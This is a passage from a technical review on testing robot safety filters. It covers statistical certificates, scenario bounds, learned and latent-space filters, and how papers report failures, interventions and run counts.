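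The method does not need independent steps, so the circularity of calibrating on recorded errors does not invalidate it. But a certificate concerns the past. It shows, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some step before certification. Using the margin now requires two further assumptions:

- The engineers know one large margin $c_{\max}$ that is always feasible and never exceeded.
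- They know a limit on how much the risk can have risen since the test, given how far the state, the action and the disturbances have changed.

The filter uses a certified margin only while $\alpha$ plus that possible rise stays within a higher limit $\alpha_0$. Otherwise, it returns to $c_{\max}$. Certificates lapse as conditions change, so new tests start at regular intervals.

Trakas and colleagues tried this with a simulated wheeled robot in a corridor and a maze, without hardware trials. In the maze they set $\alpha_0 = 0.30$ and ran each method 200 times. These are the results for one group of settings ($\alpha = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.20$):

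| Method | Average margin, as a share of $c_{\max}$ | Time to cross the maze | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin $c_{\max}$ | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |
| Certified, crude limits on how risk can rise | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| Certified, detailed limits | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |

Quantile tracking, an existing method, controls only the average share of exceedances over time. In 65.5 per cent of its runs, the estimated risk went above 30 per cent at least once. None of the certified versions did this in 200 runs. Trakas and colleagues report an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the failure rate, which is the value the zero-failure formula gives for $n = 200$.

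Most of the benefit came from detailed knowledge of how the risk could change. With crude limits, the method was almost identical to the fixed margin. In the simulation, the researchers could supply correct bounds on the disturbance's size and on how fast its distribution changed, but on a real floor someone would have to estimate both.

The guarantee is also weak over long periods. Trakas and colleagues derive that the chance of leaving the safe set within $T$ steps is at most $\delta + 1 - (1-\alpha_0)^{T-n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the earliest step at which a smaller margin can take over. With these settings, this limit reaches 100 per cent five steps after $n_0$, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety, although the robot may still stay safe.

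### Scenario bounds for barrier functions

The scenario approach draws test conditions at random and bounds the chance that a new draw would be worse than everything seen so far. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, used it to test whole robots without a model of the robot or its controller. They draw starting positions and goals at random, run the robot, and record $h$ at regular intervals. For each pair of consecutive readings, they divide the later $h$ by the absolute value of the earlier one. If the lowest ratio is negative, $h$ fell below zero, which is a violation. If it is zero or higher, they claim with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new runs would contain a violation, where $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, except that they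 require 99.9999 per cent confidence instead of 95.

They first tested three wheeled robots in the simulator of the Robotarium, a shared robot testbed whose filter keeps the robots apart. From 100 runs of 100 steps each, they obtained 10,000 pairs, a lowest ratio of 0.953 and a limit of 0.14 per cent. A further 50,000 simulated runs had a violation rate close to zero. When they repeated the procedure on the real robots, $h$ went negative in one of the 100 runs, and the lowest ratio was −3.057.

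In 400 more hardware trials, no ratio fell below −3.057. This supports the bound on the share of runs worse than the worst one seen, but that run was already a violation. The relevant figure for safety is 1 violation in 100 runs, with an exact confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.4 per cent.

A weakness of the method is that it treats 10,000 pairs from 100 runs as 10,000 independent trials. Suppose 5 per cent of runs contain a single violation. Then only 0.05 per cent of the pairs do, because each run contributes 100 pairs, and a bound on pairs hides most of the risk per run. Counting runs gives much weaker limits:

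| Test | Clean runs | Published limit | Limit counting runs, same confidence | Limit counting runs, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Robotarium | 100 | 0.14% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Unitree A1 robot dog among four obstacles | 50 | 0.19% | 24.1% | 5.8% |

The robot dog's 50 runs produced 12.5 minutes of data, which Akella and Ames present as a strength of the method. The long check on the Robotarium suggests that the simulated robots were as safe as claimed, but it used 50,000 runs, compared with 100 in the original test.

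### Combining simulated and real runs

A simulator can supply those extra runs cheaply, but its errors would bias the estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias with a small number of paired runs. In each pair, the robot and the simulator start from the same conditions. If $Y_i$ is the real outcome, $S_i$ the simulated one, $n$ the number of pairs and $N$ the number of extra simulated runs, the estimate is

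$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} S_i.$$

The estimate takes the simulator's average and corrects it by the average error in the paired real and simulated runs. Running more simulations makes the simulator's average more precise but not the correction, so the number of real runs still limits the estimate's precision.

Pairing helps only if the differences $Y_i - S_i$ vary less than the real outcomes do. When real and simulated outcomes vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. For example, suppose a filter fails in 5 of 100 real runs and the simulator also produces 5 failures. If 4 of them come from the same starts as real failures, the variance of the differences is 0.02, compared with 0.0475 for the real outcomes, so pairing helps a lot. If only 2 match, the variance is 0.06 and pairing makes the estimate less precise, even though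 the simulator's failure rate equals the real one.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up and places objects, not on a safety filter, with 60 pairs in each case:

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation | Hardware runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, a general-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
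| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

To get those correlations, they used the same random seed in both runs of a pair and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real start. In the last row, the controller nearly always did well and the simulator could not predict the remaining variation. The failures of a good safety filter may be similarly hard to predict in simulation, because they are rare and often depend on details such as a few centimetres of slip.

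The method's guarantee also assumes that the paired and extra conditions come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took most of their extra objects from a digital library because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the guarantee is only approximate in their experiments.

### After the conditions change

| Result | What it covers | After a shift |
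|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure limit or exact interval | The failure rate under the tested mix of conditions | No guarantee |
| STEP | Which of two rates is higher under the tested conditions | The order can reverse |
| E-value certificate | The risk at each step, as conditions change | Holds only while the change stays within the assumed limits |
| Scenario bound | Runs of the same length, with starts and goals drawn the same way, on the system that produced the data | No guarantee, including from simulator to hardware |
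| Paired real and simulated runs | The average real outcome over the sampled conditions | Needs new pairs under the new conditions |

A tester can still limit the failure rate in new conditions if they are a different mix of the tested ones. Suppose 300 runs without a failure, spread at random over dry and damp floors, show that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. If no kind of floor is more than five times as common in the warehouse as in the test, the failure rate there is at most 5 per cent. The test gives no limit for an untested kind of floor, such as oily concrete, where every run could fail. If a tenth of the warehouse is oily and the rest matches the test, the failure rate could be as high as $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$ per cent, and more runs on dry and damp floors can reduce only the 0.9 that comes from those floors.

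## What papers on learned-model filters have tested and reported

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current tests of learned-model filters, but they are a chosen sample and can't show how common any practice is. Three add a learned part to a filter that works in physical coordinates. The other four study latent safety filters, which work from camera images.

### Filters that learn part of the physics

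The first kind of filter usually learns a correction, called the residual, to the textbook equations of motion. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a quadrotor in 2018, and Taylor and colleagues to a Segway in 2020.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, fault the later filters of this kind on two counts. Those trained in advance make large errors once conditions change, and one that adapts in flight still violated its limits because its training lagged behind. Their own filter learns during flight, with no training beforehand. They demonstrated it on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The model is

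$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u + \hat d(x),$$

where the first two terms are the known physics and $\hat d$ is a neural network's estimate of the residual. The filter also needs a bound $D$ on how wrong that estimate could be, and it accepts only actions that meet the barrier condition for every residual within $D$ of the estimate. To set $D$, it uses conformal prediction, a method that takes a high quantile of the network's recent errors. Older errors count for less, because the wind may have changed since.

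The filter computes an action 100 times a second, but updates $D$ only ten times a second and the network twice a second. After a gust, the drone may therefore fly for half a second or more on a correction it learned in a different wind. During that time its safety depends on $D$, which can be a tenth of a second old. The bound also holds only with a chosen probability at a given moment, which is weaker than a guarantee for a whole flight.

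*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned residual model on a Unitree G1 humanoid whose walking controller was trained with reinforcement learning. The model was fitted to recordings of the real robot walking under that controller, and it predicts a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single one. A CBF filter on top of the controller then limits the probability of a violation. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using its own sensors. Because the training data come from the walking controller's runs, the robot may move in ways that are rare in the data whenever the filter overrides that controller.

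*ORN-CBF* trained a network on synthetic data to produce the barrier function itself, then tested it on two real robots. The ground robot made ten runs per method among randomly placed obstacles and avoided collisions. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. A Crazyflie drone with four laser distance sensors also avoided obstacles, while a computer on the ground did the calculations.

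Two filters from the earlier discussion of simulators and corrupted sensing fit into the same comparison:

| Filter | Robot | Learned part | Training data | Condition in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 38 g quadrotor | Residual in the equations of motion | The flight itself | Wind of 7.6 m/s |
| Yang and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | Residual and its spread | Earlier runs of the real robot | Obstacles indoors and outdoors |
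| *ORN-CBF* | Ground robot, small drone | Barrier function | Synthetic data | Real robots, random obstacle layouts |
| Rober and colleagues | Simulated quadrotor, real robot dog | Safety margin | Simulated runs | Errors in the estimated position |
| Kushwaha and Biron | Simulated systems only | Whole motion model | Simulated runs | No change to the robot |

Another laboratory can reproduce a measured shift such as a 7.6 m/s wind with a fan and an anemometer. Testing "indoors and outdoors" is more realistic but much harder to repeat. A single wind speed is only one test point, so finding the speed at which the filter fails would take a series of flights in increasingly strong wind.

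### How a latent safety filter works

All the filters above need a limit that engineers can write as a formula, such as a distance. It is hard to write a formula for when a bag of sweets will spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases from camera images, in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded runs. It compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts how an action will change $z$.
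2. A person marks the recorded images in which something has already gone wrong. From these labels they train a failure detector $\ell(z)$, which is positive for acceptable states and negative for failures.
3. They train a value function $V$ by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model predicts. Researchers call these predictions the model's imagination. The robot does not have to crash again for this step.
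4. During a run, the world model predicts the state after the proposed action. If $V$ at that state is above a threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise a safe policy, which they trained together with $V$, takes over.

The value function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$. So $V$ is the worst detector reading the robot will meet in future if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the detector gives 0.6 for a bag lying on the table. Lifting it quickly leads to a state with 0.4 and then, whatever the robot does, to a spill with −0.5. Lifting it slowly never gives less than 0.3. On the table, $V$ is 0.3, because the slow lift is still available. Halfway through the quick lift, $V$ is −0.5 although the detector still gives 0.4 and nothing has spilled.

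In a simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, an arm knocked over two blocks. The detector registered a failure at step 28, when the blocks lay flat, but $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip and no action could have kept them from falling. A filter that acts only when $V$ reaches zero would act too late if its predictions were even slightly wrong, so the team set the threshold at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm.

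Three later papers build on this design. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses situations missing from the training data. Cao and Bansal address predictions that turn out to be wrong during the run. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions such filters block. The original design and the first two of these papers use a learned world model, failure detector, value function and safe policy. Mootz and colleagues use a learned classifier that judges each action directly, and their robot brakes when the classifier rejects one.

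| Test | Change from training conditions | Runs per method | Failures | Interventions | Description of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, simulated arm lifting a block | None | 50 | 36% without the filter, 20% with it | Not stated | Rates only |
| Nakamura and colleagues, real arm lifting a bag of sweets | None | 15 | 11 without, 4 with | Not stated | Share of the bag spilled |
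| Nakamura and colleagues, real arm replaying an unsafe lift | New bag colours, black tablecloth, bags of another sweet | Not stated | Spills with 2 of the 3 other bags | Plots of $V$ over time | Suspected cause |
| Seo and colleagues, simulated arm pulling out a block | None | 1,000 | 41% without, 20% with | 37.7% of actions | Example images |
| Seo and colleagues, same task | Block size, weight and friction | Not stated separately | 52% without, 22% with | 40.0% of actions | Example images |
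| Seo and colleagues, real arm playing Jenga | None | 50 replays of failed runs | 41 with the 2025 filter of Nakamura and colleagues, 4 with the new one | 8% and 19% of actions | Example images |
| Cao and Bansal, real arm throwing a tomato into a bin | Sudden jerk, delayed images | 120 replays | Counts in charts | Successful replays that still succeeded | Suspected causes |
| Mootz and colleagues, simulated ball in a maze | None | 150 | 48% without, 7% with the least restrictive filter | Brakes used in 57% of episodes with a reachable goal | Wall and block contacts counted separately |

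The paper lists the Jenga intervention rates as 0.08 and 0.19 under a percent heading, but these values make sense only as fractions (8% and 19%).

### Scenes that the world model never saw

Seo and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of the method with a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. The training data contain no run in which the car enters one of them. When the world model predicts the result of driving into that region, the predicted car jumps out to a safe spot. The value function learns from these predictions, so it rates driving into the region as safe. Training makes the problem worse because the safe policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest value, and these impossible escapes receive very high values.

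A filter tends to be too permissive when its training data lacks a failure, and too strict when the data lacks a maneuver that would avoid one. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left, so their filter classified a state as unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several small networks (five for the robot arms) to make the same prediction as the world model. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and to disagree on others. The size of the disagreement, $u$, enters the failure detector:

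$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest disagreement they accept and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the second term is negative and the state counts as a failure, whatever the original detector gives. If even the safe policy's action leads to too much disagreement, the robot stops and waits for a person.

Conformal prediction on held-out recordings, 30 for the Jenga task, sets the threshold $\epsilon$. This guarantees that the filter seldom flags a situation like those in the training data. It does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation, because nobody has labelled examples of situations that are missing from the data. In one test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter classified 5 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, and raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 increased this to 56 per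 cent.

The benefit depends on how well the training data cover failures. Seo and colleagues trained filters for the car on 1,000 runs that never entered a state from which a collision was unavoidable, plus a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. They compared the filters' classifications with the exact answer. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

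| Random runs added | Filter of Nakamura and colleagues | Filter that also avoids unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random runs, the two filters are equally good. So for a task where engineers can safely record many failures, more data may help as much as the uncertainty estimate. On a real robot that could break something, they may have only a few dozen recorded failures.

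### Familiar scenes with different physics

Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter for the sweets only on red bags of Skittles on a wooden table. To test it under changed conditions, they replayed a recorded motion that spills the bag, with the filter on. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. They also tried three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and feel like paper, and the filter failed to prevent spills with two of them. With one of those two, it began to override the motion but couldn't stop the spill.

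They suspect that the image encoder, a large network pretrained on other images, recognises all the bags as similar objects, while the part of the world model that predicts motion has learned only how a Skittles bag behaves. They report this useful result in its own figure, but their list of contributions mentions only the new Skittles colours and backgrounds, so a reader who stops at the introduction will think that the filter generalised in every test. They also don't state how many runs they did per bag. If they did only one, the lack of failures with a purple bag rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

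Cao and Bansal deliberately created a shift of the same type. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Seo and colleagues' ensemble of networks did not detect the change, and the car collided. The images and steering commands in the slippery region look like those in the training data, so all the networks made the same wrong prediction. Disagreement between networks can reveal an unfamiliar input, but not a change in the consequence of a familiar one.

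A second existing method, ACoFi, adjusts the filter's threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its training target. It also failed in this test, because the value function and its target came from the same wrong world model and were consistent with each other.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. At each step they compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one computed from the new camera image. This is similar to the barrier loss $Y_t$, but in latent space. They use recent errors to choose a radius $q$, then replace the value at the predicted state with the lowest value within that radius:

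$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

For example, if the value at the predicted state is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.15, the original filter lets the action through, but the new filter overrides it if some state within the radius has a value of 0.05.

The radius adapts during the run through a working error rate, which starts at 0.2 in the experiments. Each time the real state lands outside the radius, this rate falls by 0.04 and the radius tends to grow. Each time it lands inside, the rate rises by 0.01 and the radius tends to shrink. These changes balance when the state lands outside on one step in five. A fixed upper limit keeps the radius from growing so large that it includes states that make no physical sense.

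The formal guarantee is weak with the settings used on the real arm. With a probability of at least 75 per cent, it limits the share of steps outside the radius to at most $0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a 20-second run at 15 steps a second, $T$ is 300 and the limit is about 51 per cent. The guarantee also covers errors in the latent state, not failures, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true after a shift.

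The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. A real robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan toward a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. The conditions were normal, with a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and with camera images that were ten frames (two-thirds of a second) old. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. With the jerk, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues and ACoFi mostly failed, but Seo and colleagues' filter and the new one still worked. With old images, only the new filter did well, rescuing twice as many throws as the next best.

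The new method makes the filter more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it starts each run with the largest permitted radius to cover the early steps. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with about 18 for the other filters. That fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second but would be too slow for a drone.

Seo and colleagues also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Their filter's failure rate rose only from 20 to 22 per cent with one controller, but from 15 to 31 per cent with a second, which had learned from demonstrations. With the second controller, the filter overrode 38 per cent of actions on the normal blocks but only 22 per cent on the changed ones, where failures were more common.

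### Detector accuracy and failures in use

Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for their filter on a simulated car, where 1 is perfect. The car drives at a fixed speed and steers around one obstacle, which is simple enough to compute exactly which states are unsafe. They compared their image-based filter with one that received the car's exact position:

| | Image-based filter | Filter with exact position |
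|---|---|---|
| Safe states, classified as safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Safe states, classified as unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe states, classified as unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe states, classified as safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Starts from which the car stayed safe | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The published F1 scores can be reproduced from the table only if "safe" is the class to detect. If "unsafe" is the class to detect, the image-based filter scores 0.948. F1 also gives equal weight to missed unsafe states and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a robot. The other filter has the higher F1 score, even though it missed 5 per cent of the unsafe states and the image-based filter missed 1.4 per cent (0.3 out of 22.0).

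Neither figure predicts what happens when the filter drives. The last row covers runs from 250 starting states where the exact solution guarantees that the car can stay safe. The image-based filter missed fewer dangers but failed in 10 of these runs, compared with 6 for the other filter, although a gap of four runs could be chance. A filter has to choose good evasive actions as well as recognise danger, and the score measures only recognition. The score is also an average over a grid of all states, most of which are easy to classify. A filtered robot whose controller keeps driving it towards an obstacle spends much of its time near the boundary of the safe set, where errors are more likely.

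Closed-loop results can hide hard cases in the same way. In Seo and colleagues' version of the car test, with 50 random runs in the training data, the earlier filter kept the car safe from 98 per cent of about 10,000 starting states and the new one from 97 per cent. On 181 difficult starts, with the car pointed at the obstacle, the earlier filter succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the new one 82 per cent. The new filter is clearly better where filters matter most, but 181 starts are too few to affect the overall average much. Even allowing for rounding, the totals imply that it failed more often than the earlier filter on the remaining starts. The paper reports both sets of figures, and readers need both to compare the filters.

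### Relative reductions and base rates

In their introduction, Nakamura and colleagues report a 63.6 per cent decrease in failures with the filter. The figure comes from tests on a real arm, in which a run failed if even one sweet fell out of an open bag. The arm failed in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a decrease of $(11-4)/11 = 63.6$ per cent. The team had trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the open bag without a spill, and 150 in which sweets fell out.

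After the reduction, the robot still spilled in more than a quarter of its runs, with an exact 95 per cent interval of 8 to 55 per cent. The 63.6 per cent decrease doesn't show this, because a drop from 11 to 4 failures in 1,500 runs would give the same figure. The improvement is probably real, since a split at least as uneven as 11 against 4 would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time.

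The size of the reduction also depends on the controller. The team deliberately trained a bad controller by recording demonstrations with the bag's opening sealed, so that it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. They also trained a good one, which spilled a single sweet in 1 of 15 runs both with and without the filter, a reduction of zero. A filter tested with a worse controller has more spills to prevent, so it can show a larger percentage reduction.

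| Test | Without | With | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, simulated arm | 36% | 20% | 44% | 16 points |
| Nakamura and colleagues, bag, bad controller | 73% | 27% | 64% | 47 points |
| Nakamura and colleagues, bag, good controller | 7% | 7% | 0% | 0 points |
| Seo and colleagues, simulated arm | 41% | 20% | 51% | 21 points |
| Seo and colleagues, Jenga replays | 100% | 8% | 92% | 92 points |

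For the Jenga tests, Seo and colleagues replayed only runs in which the tower had collapsed, so the base rate of failure was 100 per cent. This is an efficient way to compare two filters, and the difference between 41 and 4 failures in 50 replays is far too large to be due to chance. But the lower failure rate, 8 per cent, is not the rate at which the tower would fall in normal play. Seo and colleagues also don't say whether the 50 replayed runs were among the 90 failures in the training data. If they were, the world model had already been trained on those collapses.

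The bag tests have a different selection problem, because Nakamura and colleagues counted only runs in which the arm grasped the bag. They recorded until each method had 15 such runs and did not report how many grasps missed. If the filter's overrides made the arm miss more often, the results would not show it. SAFTER's travel times have the same problem, because its developers averaged them over successful episodes only.

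This paper is strongest in measuring the severity of failures as well as their number. Without the filter, the bad controller often spilled about 85 per cent of the bag. With the filter, three of the four failures spilled a single sweet each, and the fourth spilled 24 per cent of the bag. In a binary count, one spilled sweet and an emptied bag are equal failures, so the count understates what the filter achieved.

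### Time in violation and runs with a violation

The four latent-filter papers count failures by run. Many papers on barrier functions report the share of time, or of control steps, in violation instead. The two can differ by any amount. Suppose two filters each make 100 runs of 200 steps, and both are in violation for 1 per cent of all steps:

| | Steps in violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
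| Filter A | All 200 steps of one run | 1 of 100 |
| Filter B | 2 steps in every run | 100 of 100 |

Filter A rarely fails, but its failures are severe, while filter B fails briefly every time. B is much worse if the violation is a collision with a person. If B's violation is only a slightly excessive tilt, A may be worse, because its drone probably fell over.

The repaired delivery drone of Yu and colleagues, from the discussion of falsification, spent 0.87 per cent of its time in the unsafe region, or 52 seconds over 50 two-minute runs. The percentage would be the same whether the drone spent about a second there in every run or all 52 seconds there in one run. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the number of runs with a violation and the length of the longest violation, both of which are already in the logs.

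### Failures without needless interventions

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an older learned method that blocks actions above a chosen level of estimated risk. When they lowered that level from 0.1 to 0.05, SQRL's failure rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent, but the share of runs in which the robot neither failed nor finished rose from 4 to 70 per cent. The failure rate alone would make the lower level look like an improvement.

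Seo and colleagues report success, failure and incompletion separately, and their results show a similar trade-off. One variant of their filter uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which also rises in familiar situations where the outcome is random. It had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, 18 per cent, but 28 per cent of its runs were incomplete and it overrode half of all actions. The version they recommend failed in 20 per cent of runs and left 8 per cent incomplete.

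That 8 per cent is for the controller in the main results, which had learned by trial and error. With the controller that had learned from demonstrations, the same filter left 28 per cent of runs incomplete, compared with 4 per cent without a filter. The paper reports this in an appendix. This result helps explain why Cao and Bansal, who also used a controller trained on demonstrations, found that Seo and colleagues' filter often stalled their simulated arm. In that test, when the images were delayed or the time step of the world model's predictions was changed, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures and Cao and Bansal's had the most successes. Cao and Bansal's abstract claims significantly fewer failures than existing latent filters, but under those shifts the claim holds against only two of the three filters they compared with.

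The appendix also shows that adding the original filter, by Nakamura and colleagues, to the controller trained on demonstrations raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent, and from 58 to 62 per cent with changed blocks. A test that compares only two filters, as the Jenga replays did, can't reveal such an increase because it doesn't include a run without a filter.

Replaying recorded runs makes needless interventions harder to see. The recording continues regardless of what the filter does, so the robot never gets stuck in the cycle of proposed and rejected actions that stalled the simulated arm. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and partly make up for it by also replaying successful throws and counting how many still succeed with the filter on. Seo and colleagues replayed only failures, where almost any intervention is welcome.

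Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter has to block because it can't distinguish them from dangerous ones. A world model's encoder learns to keep information that helps the model predict, so it may discard details that matter only for safety. A safe scene and a dangerous one can then produce nearly the same latent state, and any filter that uses that state must treat them alike.

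To measure this, they divide the latent states and actions of recorded runs into groups of similar ones, called cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action must block all of cells 2 and 3. This also blocks 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 per cent, and there is a proof that no filter of this type can do better on the same data.

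One study tested filters on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A block stands at a random place, visible to the camera but not detectable by the ball's motion sensors. The study compared three inputs to the filter: the world model's latent state, the latent state of a world model trained with safety labels, and the output of a small separate encoder trained only on those labels. It calibrated each filter to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

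| | World model's own latent state | World model trained with safety labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, if the block was the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions blocked | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

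All three filters have the same overall miss rate, but the first accepts about 15 per cent of the actions that would hit the block, because its latent state contains almost nothing about the block. The overall rate mostly reflects walls, which make up most of the dangers in the data and can be avoided using the motion sensors alone. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, blocking the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

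The filters rank in opposite orders in the last two rows. With the separate encoder, the planner reaches as many goals as it does without a filter, but it also has the most contacts of the three filters, nearly all of them with walls. This may be partly because the ball keeps moving under this filter, while the other two often stop it. Without any filter, 48 per cent of episodes ended in a contact, so all three filters are a large improvement.

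The overlap depends on how finely the data is divided, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap falls to 37 per cent. If each cell were small enough to hold only one action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The ranking of the three designs stayed broadly the same at each resolution tested.

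A low overlap also doesn't guarantee a permissive filter, because the classifier matters too. The same small classifier blocked 16.1 per cent of safe actions when it received the separate encoder's output, but 25.9 per cent when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, although those positions contain everything relevant. The 2 per cent miss rate was calibrated on random pushes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the different actions proposed by a planner heading for a goal.

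## How far selective reporting is documented, and the remedies tried

The filter papers leave gaps, such as the missed grasps that nobody counted in the bag tests, but these gaps may not all be selective reporting. The term covers four separate practices, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Practice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Two counts of published papers | Strong for robot learning in general |
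| Testing only nominal conditions, the ones the team tuned the robot for | Counts of related habits, and measured drops under perturbation | Moderate |
| Showing only chosen runs | Testimony, and one count from a neighbouring field | Weak |
| Never submitting a failed study | A large survey of researchers in all sciences | Good for science in general, thin for robotics |

An auditor can tally the run counts and test conditions that papers report. Papers usually don't mention discarded runs or abandoned studies, so the evidence about these comes mostly from what researchers report about themselves and each other.

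Nobody seems to have audited papers on safety filters, with or without learned models, for selective reporting. The counts below come from robot learning in general or from other sciences, and the rates in filter papers could be higher or lower.

### Too few runs

Arkhangelskiy tabulated 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on learned robot controllers. Most of the controllers were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Eight of the 13 teams usually made between 10 and 20 runs per condition. One made about 25, and for the other four the table gives only "tens" or no standard number. None of the papers gives a confidence interval or a paired test, although one mentions a standard error, which carries similar information. The team behind one model, RT-2, made about 6,000 runs in total, but only 10 to 15 per task. Arkhangelskiy calculates that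 estimating a single success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 runs.

Arkhangelskiy doesn't explain the choice of papers and published the table to argue for PhAIL. But the table names every paper, so anyone can check the counts.

Abuelsamen's larger survey of robot hands found a similar pattern. Of its 113 papers, 89 include experiments on a real robot, and 70 of those report the number of runs. In 39 papers the count is per condition, most commonly 10, with a median of 15. Another 24 give only a total, between 12 and 750, and the basis of the count is unclear in the remaining 7. About two-thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards give a count, compared with three-fifths of earlier ones, but the counts have not grown.

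Abuelsamen first counted 34 real-robot papers with no run count, then corrected the figure to 19. The survey's database allowed only one whole number per paper, so the field was left empty for papers that gave a separate count for each task, and the tally recorded them as giving none. When Abuelsamen rechecked the 34 papers, the reading notes for 15 of them already contained a count. The correction lowered the share of real-robot papers that seemed to omit a run count from 38 to 21 per cent.

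The true share may be lower still, because the check covered only the notes, which were written with help from a language model. If the notes missed a count that a paper gave, the paper would still appear not to report one, and such omissions always make the field look worse than it is. Similar checks raised the number of papers with a stated success criterion from 79 to 98, and those with a stated count of unseen test objects from 32 to 39.

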